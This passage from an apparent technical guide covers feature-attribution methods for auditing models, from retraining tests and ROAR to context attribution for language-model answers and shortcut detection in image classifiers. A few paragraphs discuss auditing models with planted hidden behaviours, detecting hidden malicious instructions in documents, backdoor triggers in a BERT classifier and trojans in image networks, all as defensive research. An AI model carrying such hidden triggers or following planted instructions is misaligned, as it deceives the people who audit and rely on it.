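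The auditor needs model class reliance, which is the range of reliance on a feature across all accurate models of a given type. If even the highest reliance on postcode is small, the auditor can expect any accurate model of that type to make little use of it. If the range is wide, the developer could have chosen an accurate model that relies on postcode heavily or slightly, and only a test of the delivered model will show which. A lender could not then defend its use of postcode by saying that accuracy required it.

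### Cost and newer alternatives

For 20 features, LOCO with five blocks and five seeds takes 21 × 5 × 5 = 525 training runs, because the auditor trains the full model and 20 reduced ones for each combination of block and seed. That is feasible for a small credit model but not for a large neural network. An exact Shapley calculation would need more than a million feature sets.

Williamson and Feng reduce the number of models to retrain by sampling feature sets, favoring very small and very large ones, and fitting a weighted regression to the results, as KernelSHAP does. They prove that the number of sampled sets only has to grow in proportion to the number of cases. Many draws repeat a set, so the method needs fewer models than draws. The intensive-care analysis used 119 distinct sets and took two hours for each kind of model, compared with about 20 hours for KernelSHAP and a few minutes for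 TreeSHAP. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that a large dataset could still require thousands of models.

Du and colleagues' method avoids retraining. It converts the features into independent hidden variables, measures the importance of each, and distributes that importance among the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with the hidden variable. The method extends a classical formula for dividing R² in linear regression. With the lender's correlation of 0.8 between income and postcode, the classical formula gives 17 and 8, the same as the Shapley version.

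The new scores depend on how the analyst constructs the hidden variables. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, two identical features each get all of the explained variance, whereas the classical formula would give each about half. They say that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable. Their method can help an auditor find features that carry the same predictive signal as a forbidden one, but it describes the data, so it would give postcode a positive score even if the lender had delivered F.

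Auditors can also save work by using a tabular foundation model, a pretrained neural network that takes a table of labelled cases as input and predicts new cases without further training. To "retrain" without postcode, they delete the postcode column and run the model again. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) compares two such models with three kinds of boosted tree and a linear method in 48 simulated settings where the true importance of every feature is known.

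On average, LOCO ranked features more accurately with either foundation model than with any of the boosted trees. For nonlinear relationships, the average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81–0.82 for the foundation models and 0.74–0.78 for the trees. When the outcome depended only on products of features, it was 0.73–0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65–0.71 for the trees. The foundation models were not reliably better at identifying which features had any importance. They did worse than the trees in one difficult setting with 50 features, strong correlations and an outcome that depended only on products.

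The trees may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers limited their tuning and did not retune them after removing a feature. The foundation models needed so much computation that the researchers had to restrict parts of the study. An auditor who has the lender's data but not its training code could still use a foundation model to estimate what postcode adds. This would be an estimate about the data, though, and the lender's own training procedure might make more or less use of postcode.

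### Grading attribution methods by retraining

Researchers have also used retraining to judge attribution methods themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a method correctly identifies the important pixels, they argued, a network trained on images without those pixels should do badly. The test works as follows:

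1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

Retraining is meant to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of pixels reduced its accuracy to about 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

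They tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, at every level of removal and on all three collections. SmoothGrad did no better. Two related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

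Later work suggests that the test produces much of this apparently damning result for the methods auditors use most.

ROAR measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed features, whereas an attribution is supposed to describe what the original model used. In the lending example, an attribution for G correctly ranks postcode first. ROAR removes postcode and trains a new model, which predicts perfectly from income, so the error is 0 and the correct attribution gets the worst possible grade. If an incorrect attribution ranked income first, ROAR would remove income instead, the error would rise to 9, and the attribution would get a better grade.

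Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attributions describe, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information has been removed, so they test several levels of removal. They used an artificial dataset of 16 features, four of them informative, to show that ROAR can expose a bad ranking. When they removed features in the worst possible order, the retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look good. However, the informative features in that dataset were the ones a good model would use, so the example could not reveal the problem with G.

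A second objection is that the test may favour blurry attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished maps without using the model or the data. Such changes cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. On three image collections, blurrier maps tended to score better, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant of the test. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so the network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them but cannot infer a whole missing patch.

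*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect in a small experiment. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method made their ROAR results match those of the two leading methods, whose maps were already smooth.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026) identify a further problem with the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain until the end, even though they can be highly informative. Part of a bird may count against the label "kite" because it is even stronger evidence for another species, but a new network can still use it to recognise a kite once the better evidence is gone.

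In the 2018 experiments, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues removed the signs by squaring each score before ranking the pixels. The basic methods then went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The signs therefore seem to explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than the rest.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the others. A good attribution method should then preserve the model's accuracy. In the fastest version, they retrain only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training passes, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Because the other layers stay fixed, the retrained model also stays closer to the original. In small experiments, they reproduced ROAR's worse-than-random results, but Integrated Gradients ranked first in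 all their tests that kept the highest-scoring pixels.

That ranking is weaker support than it seems. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they treated its win as a sign that their tests work. They also filled in removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had tried a keep-based test in 2018 and found that it barely distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues did get one result that went against Integrated Gradients: on a transformer network trained on ImageNet, it did hardly better than random, while a version averaged over noisy inputs did well.

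*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly under ROAR, and took this as a sign that methods need to be tested on benchmarks even when they satisfy good axioms. Cai and colleagues instead took the conflict between this kind of result and theory as a sign that the benchmark was faulty. The lending example supports their suspicion of ROAR, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients is accurate.

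ROAR also takes too much computation for most audits. The 2018 study trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. The 2019 study needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and using ImageNet would have taken more computation than was available. An auditor can check whether an attribution describes the delivered model by changing the highlighted features and running that model again, rather than a retrained one, which takes far less computation. If she does use a retraining test, she should rank features by the size of their scores as well as by their signed values, and include a blurred random map among the controls.

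## Attributing the output of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text it has already written. An auditor may want to know which parts of the prompt led to an answer. But a prompt has no fixed columns such as income and postcode, and an answer is text rather than a number, so the auditor must first decide what to treat as features and which number to attribute.

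### Choosing the features and the output

A feature can be a token, a word, a sentence or a document that a search tool has added to the prompt. Smaller features locate an influence more precisely, but there are more of them to test, and deleting them damages the grammar more.

Most methods keep the model's original answer fixed and calculate how probable it would be after a change to the prompt. For a prompt *x* and an answer *R* with tokens *r*₁ to *r*_m,

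log *p*(*R* | *x*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

To attribute one sentence of the answer, the auditor adds up only that sentence's terms. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the original answer's tokens into the context instead of sampling new ones. This takes one run of the model per altered prompt and has no sampling error, but the auditor needs the token probabilities, which some services do not provide.

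When the auditor scores a fixed answer, the score also depends on how that answer is worded. If deleting a sentence makes the model write "Yes, approve" instead of "Approved", the probability of "Approved" falls although the decision is the same. If the output is a decision, the auditor can tell the model to answer with one of two words and attribute the difference between their log-probabilities.

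Alternatively, the auditor can sample new answers and count how often a behaviour appears. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, in *Would this change your answer?*. The model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after they were renamed "a" and "b". Sampling measures the behaviour itself, but small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

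*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for services that return only text. The method uses previously collected answers to train a substitute model that scores how well a prompt sentence and an answer sentence fit together. The substitute then guides the training of a small network that produces attributions without further queries. The accuracy of those attributions is limited by how well the substitute imitates the real model.

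### What deleting text does to its meaning

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a classifier's output from positive to negative, which is correct because the new sentence makes the opposite claim. The result shows that the model's output depends on "never", but not that the model treats it as a positive word, as a chart of single-word scores would suggest.

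Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "she" may then refer to no one. A placeholder keeps the other words in position but can cause the missingness bias described earlier. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gradually reduce the model's attention to a token, and note that researchers have not agreed on one way to do this. An auditor should therefore record the deletion rule, as she would record a value function. To test whether a postcode influences the output, she can often substitute another postcode instead of deleting it, which leaves the sentence intact.

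### Fitting a linear formula to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the idea behind LIME to the documents in a prompt. They look for text that caused a statement, which need not be text that supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence should get a high score. The method works as follows:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
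2. Generate an answer and choose a statement in it to explain.
3. Draw *n* random subsets of the sources, with every subset equally likely, and delete the other sources from the prompt.
4. For each shortened prompt *i*, calculate the probability *p*ᵢ of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, *y*ᵢ = log[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)].
5. Fit a linear formula by minimising

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

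where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if prompt *i* contains source *j* and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*ⱼ are the attributions.

Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The last term, the LASSO penalty, sets most weights to zero. This lets the method work with fewer shortened prompts than sources if only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 shortened prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences because two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

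Suppose a lender's prompt contains one sentence about income and one about postcode, and the model answers "approve" with probability 0.9 if the income sentence is present and 0.5 otherwise. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0, so without the penalty, income gets a weight of 2.2 and postcode gets 0. Now suppose either sentence is enough to raise the probability to 0.9. Deleting only one sentence doesn't change the probability, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, whereas the linear formula gives each sentence a weight of 1.1.

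Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarising news articles. With 32 deletions per statement, the method matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention weights came close to the method's performance on Llama but did badly on Phi, so an auditor should not assume they work on a new model.

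### Finding words that act together

In the case where either sentence is enough, the linear formula is wrong by 0.55 for all four possible prompts. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids such errors by adding terms for groups of features:

*f*(*S*) = Σ_T (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *F*(*T*),

where *S* is the set of features left in the prompt, *T* runs over all groups, and |*S* ∩ *T*| counts the features in both. In the example, *F* is 1.65 for the empty group and −0.55 for income, postcode and the pair. With both sentences present, the sum is 1.65 + 0.55 + 0.55 − 0.55 = 2.2, as it should be.

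A prompt with 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of features, so SPEX relies on only a few groups having a noticeable effect on the output. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, to choose which features to mask, so that the pattern of outputs identifies the important groups. This still takes about 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the cost about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, a pattern that boosted decision trees learn well. Their method:

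1. masks random sets of features and records the model's outputs;
2. fits boosted trees that predict the output from the mask;
3. calculates the trees' group coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, about 200 of which were enough in two of the tasks;
4. optionally re-estimates these coefficients from the recorded outputs.

ProxySPEX was tested on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, using DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and CLIP. Its predictions of the output under new random masks were roughly 15–25% more faithful, measured by R², than those of a linear LASSO formula. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of runs grew, while the linear formula stopped. For a prompt of 64 sentences, the paper's settings require between 768 and 3,072 runs, so the gain over ContextCite requires a lot of computation.

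Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a known mistake by GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed this error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of those two occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. An auditor could test this explanation by replacing those four words and asking again.

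### How well the scores predict deletions, and at what cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For each of many random deletions, the analyst adds up the scores of the remaining sources, then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on three models and three datasets:

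| Method | How it scores a source | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Weight in a linear formula | 0.77–0.97 |
| AttriBoT | Approximate leave-one-out effect | 0.75–0.94 |
| TracLLM | Search combined with deletion | 0.64–0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style score from stored examples | 0.11–0.56 |

ContextCite has an advantage on LDS because it fits its formula to the same kind of random deletions that LDS uses. When Trinh and colleagues deleted only the top-scoring source on Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's choice reduced the answer's log-probability more than ContextCite's on all three datasets. Each random deletion also removes about half the text, so a method with a high LDS may still predict poorly the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt.

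Exact leave-one-out scores would settle that narrower question, but computing them takes one run per source. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation through approximations, such as using smaller substitute models, but these make the scores less faithful to the target model. Liaw and colleagues present an algorithm with a guaranteed error bound. It calculates how the output and its gradient change as many tokens fade at once along random directions, then reconstructs each token's effect from the results. With 99% probability, every error is at most proportional to a chosen ε. The number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, so halving the error roughly doubles the calls, but their number does not grow with prompt length.

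The guarantee depends on a stability condition: the joint effects of fading many tokens must shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues found a decay consistent with this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and their estimates were accurate on a small retrieval task. The method needs access to the model's internals, and its guarantee covers the effects of fading attention to text, not of cutting that text from the prompt.

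Agents, which take a series of actions with tools, make attribution harder because an action may depend on a note that the agent wrote several steps earlier. A single attribution may stop at the note and miss the document that the note was based on. *Tokengeist* (2026) therefore repeats the attribution from each source it finds. With ContextCite scores on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%, though each ContextCite call took 64 runs over the conversation. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses gradients from small open models instead of the acting model. Its full system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the record and named a source. This method is useful when the auditor has only a transcript, but its scores come from a different model from the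 one that acted.

### Knowledge in the weights and the lack of retraining

A prompt sentence can get a low score because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned the same information in training. Retraining the model without that information would distinguish the two cases, but auditors can rarely do this. Developers seldom release the training data, the same fact may appear in thousands of documents, and a single training run is very expensive. Even an 8-billion-parameter model may need more than a trillion tokens of training text, and LOCO needs many runs.

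Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset, is the usual substitute. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents using LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. They then compared attributions before and after fine-tuning for prompts that contained passages from those documents. The overlap between the two rankings, which counts the top places most, was only 0.34–0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When they used the attribution scores to guess whether a passage's content was also in the weights, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

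Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But the lower score may be correct for an auditor who wants to know what deleting the passage would do, since the fine-tuned model relies less on the passage. It would mislead her only if she concluded that the passage's content played no part. Unlike LOCO, fine-tuning adds knowledge to a model and cannot show how the model would behave if it had never learned something.

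### Audits with planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model and then check whether an auditor finds it. *Pando* (2026) applies this test to target models with planted decision rules. An auditing model, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the target's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to new inputs. The tools included gradient attribution, several methods for reading the target's internal activity, and the target's own explanations of its answers.

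Gradient attribution raised accuracy on new inputs by 3–5 percentage points over the ten examples alone. It raised the F1 score for naming the rule's input fields by 16.8 points; this score penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. The accuracy gain may be smaller because attributions do not show where a rule's thresholds lie. The target model's own explanations worked best when they were honest and did worse when they were not, so attribution is most useful when the auditor cannot trust those explanations.

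Attribution is also good at finding planted text. In ContextCite's tests, a malicious instruction hidden in a document was the top-scoring source more than 95% of the time. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) trained a BERT classifier to react to rare strings such as "tq", which then stood out in the classifier's token scores. Both tests are fairly easy, since the planted text has a strong effect and looks out of place once somebody points to it.

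Two larger evaluations provide no evidence for or against input attribution. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tried 13 sets of tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, but none of the sets included input attribution. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read internal activity. They excluded tools that alter the prompt because they used prompt changes to establish the correct answer.

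There is little evidence that attribution scores have found naturally occurring faults that direct questions missed. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports case studies in which its gradient method revealed implicit political biases, but these did not compare the method with prompting. The better evidence comes from editing inputs directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) varied the inputs to three decision tasks and found that gender, race, language fluency and writing formality affected decisions without appearing in the models' stated reasoning. Every model tested had at least one such influence. Some of the edits may have changed more than the intended attribute, so each finding needs a follow-up test.

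### Can ordinary training support faithful attributions?

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that post hoc attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful, because standard training rewards only good predictions. They set two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the model's training must have included that kind of change. Gradients can fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a whole word. Methods that insert zeros or arbitrary masks can fail the second. Madsen and colleagues concede that each method "can in principle succeed".

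They propose Steerling-8B instead, a model that learns by reconstructing masked tokens, so masks are a familiar input. A token's score is how much the output's logit falls when the token is replaced with a mask. After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2–16 times as much computation.

A particular attribution can be right even without a general guarantee. An auditor can test its predictions for a given prompt by deleting text, and the LDS results show that such predictions are often good. Liaw and colleagues' theorem also applies to already trained models if the stability condition holds. The objection about unfamiliar inputs is weaker for removing whole documents than for masking words, because a prompt with one fewer document is often an ordinary prompt.

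Training with masks also leaves some problems unsolved. Masking tokens one at a time still misses duplicated text. A model good at reconstructing masked words may also infer a missing word from its neighbours, so a low score could mean only that the word was easy to guess. And an auditor usually has to examine whatever model the developer has deployed, which may not have been trained with masks. The auditor can check that model's attributions by comparing the effect of deleting the highest-scoring passages with the effect of deleting random passages of the same length.

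## Searching for shortcuts learned from the training data

Deleting a passage or changing a postcode tests something the auditor already suspects. She may also need to find faults nobody suspects, such as shortcuts. A shortcut usually does not lower a model's accuracy on test data from the same source, because the test data contain it too. Feature attribution has exposed some well-known shortcuts in image models, but controlled tests have been less encouraging.

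### Two searches that succeeded

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) used heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation to examine two classifiers that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 labelled photographs. When the deep neural network classified horse photographs, its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a text tag giving the picture's source.

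The researchers then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Individual heatmaps were enough to reveal the tag, but not a second shortcut that the deep network had learned. That network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps by similarity. Changing the padding method then had a strong effect on the network's output.

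DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to expect a shortcut because published models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned from positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mainly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

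To find out what the networks were using, the researchers applied Expected Gradients, a method that averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much.

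They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where the shoulders usually appeared in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

The swaps are better evidence than the attribution maps. DeGrave and colleagues say that methods such as Expected Gradients provably give credit to important pixels. As with Shapley values, however, a pixel that the model uses can still score zero. The networks could still identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so testing on outside data could also miss a shortcut based on either.

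### From local scores to a search of the whole dataset

Nobody can inspect 100,000 heatmaps, so the auditor has to summarise them. For tabular data, the usual summary is the mean absolute score,

*M*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |φⱼ(*x*ᵢ)|,

where φⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is feature *j*'s score for case *i*. Without the absolute values, positive and negative scores cancel. For model F, income's marginal Shapley value is +5 for half the applicants and −5 for the rest, so the plain average is 0 and the mean absolute score is 5.

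Averaging a feature's absolute attribution scores across all cases can hide a shortcut that affects few of them. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points for a high income, which half the applicants have, and 40 points for an old form code that appears on 1% of applications. The marginal Shapley values for the form code are +39.6 for applicants who have it and −0.4 for everyone else.

| Summary of the scores | Income | Form code |
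|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0 |
| Median absolute score | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute score | 2 | 0.8 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 4.0 |
| Mean absolute score among applicants with the code | 2 | 39.6 |

Income ranks first by the median and the mean, while the form code ranks first by the root mean square, which gives more weight to large scores. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore use at least one summary sensitive to rare, large scores.

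The last row is an example of a slice, a group of cases that the auditor selects using information in the records, such as the branch, hospital or scanner. Slicing works well if she knows which records to separate. She can also slice by outcome, for instance to compare the model's errors with its correct predictions.

Images raise a further problem, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships, which a network may recognise by the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. The average of the heatmaps highlights the middle of the image and hides all three strategies. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), looks for separate groups of maps instead:

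1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix of links. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. Show a person examples from each group.

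For the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four groups. In one, the Fisher vector classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it used the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), a review, describes a follow-up method that tries to remove such shortcuts from a model after training.

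SpRAy finds different patterns in the maps, but a person has to decide which are faults. It can miss a shortcut that the model uses in every image, because that shortcut may not form a separate group. Shrinking the maps can also erase a very small mark.

### Planting shortcuts to test the methods

Readers cannot tell from the published successes how often a search fails. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

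To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score, which measures how often adding the planted signal to an image changes the network's prediction to the class with the shortcut. They computed it on images that did not contain the signal and that the network assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if its score exceeded 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They trained five networks of each kind with different random seeds.

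They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. They call values of 0.2–0.4 weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The "ideal" map highlights only the planted signal. The table gives the range of average values across the three tasks.

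| Maps compared | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: spurious network on images with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern: spurious and normal networks on clean images | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
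| False alarm: spurious and normal networks on images with the signal | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm: normal network on images with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

When the tag was in the image, the maps of spurious networks usually highlighted it, and results for the stripes were similar. None of the methods reliably located the blur, although the paper's figures for blur are not entirely consistent. The main results give values of 0.13–0.21 for the comparison with the ideal map, but an appendix table on bone age gives 0.49–0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

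The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it. With the plain gradient, maps from normal dog-breed networks matched the ideal map slightly better than maps from spurious networks did (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could not tell from the map whether the network used the tag.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told that the model might rely on spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study covered TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images, and a ranking of the training images with the most influence on a prediction.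 A control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV had an advantage, because it can only score a concept that someone has already chosen to test.

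SmoothGrad helped somewhat, since people who saw it rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, with or without the warning, while the control group did not rate it lower. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment. A quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so the study is weaker evidence about professional auditors.

### How far the similarity figures support the conclusion

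Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an auditor who has only clean images cannot use the attribution methods to discover that a network relies on a tag or stripes. They argue that the auditor will not notice a problem if the network's maps on those images are similar to a normal network's. But when the shortcut was the tag, the similarity was only 0.32–0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak or barely above weak on their own scale. By their reasoning, maps that differ this much should make an auditor suspicious.

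In practice, an auditor has only the model she is auditing and no normal version to compare it with, so a map that differs from a normal model's can still look ordinary to her. The paper also reports no similarity figure for two normal networks trained with different seeds. If that figure were also about 0.35, even an auditor with a normal network could not attribute the difference to a shortcut.

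Guided backpropagation fits the paper's argument better, since its maps for spurious and normal networks were at least moderately similar. This is unsurprising, since its maps also changed little in the randomisation tests described earlier.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a tag has little need for attributions. She can add the tag to clean images and count how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate the spurious score. This test separated networks that relied on a spurious signal from normal ones by a wide margin, whereas their attribution maps often looked alike. Earlier work by Adebayo and others (2020) had found that attributions could identify spurious signals, but the researchers knew in advance which signal to look for.

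If an auditor uses attributions to confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the signal and computing attributions for the class linked to it. An attribution map for the wrong class, or for an image without the signal, may show nothing unusual.

Attributions can suggest what to test when an auditor is looking for an unknown shortcut, but only if the auditor examines images that contain it. If a share *q* of the images contain the shortcut, a random sample of *n* images will miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If a fifth of horse photographs carry a source tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tag about 89% of the time. If a mark appears on only 1% of images, the auditor would need to sample 299 for a 95% chance of including one. The auditor must then notice the shortcut in the attribution map and recognise it as a problem, which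 is easier with a text tag than with a slight blur.

Attribution methods may fail to reveal a shortcut even when the sample contains many examples of it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image network. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the network give an answer chosen by whoever planted it. Even when given images that contained the triggers, the 16 attribution methods tested often failed to identify them. A real auditor would have a harder task because she would not know which images to use.

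The earlier successes are compatible with these results. The source tag and the blue padding were real discoveries, but both were visible in images the researchers already had. DeGrave and colleagues knew how the data had been collected and had seen performance fall at new hospitals, so they were looking for a difference between two sources.

### Signals in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot see it. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network being explained had learned a shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on networks it has not seen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

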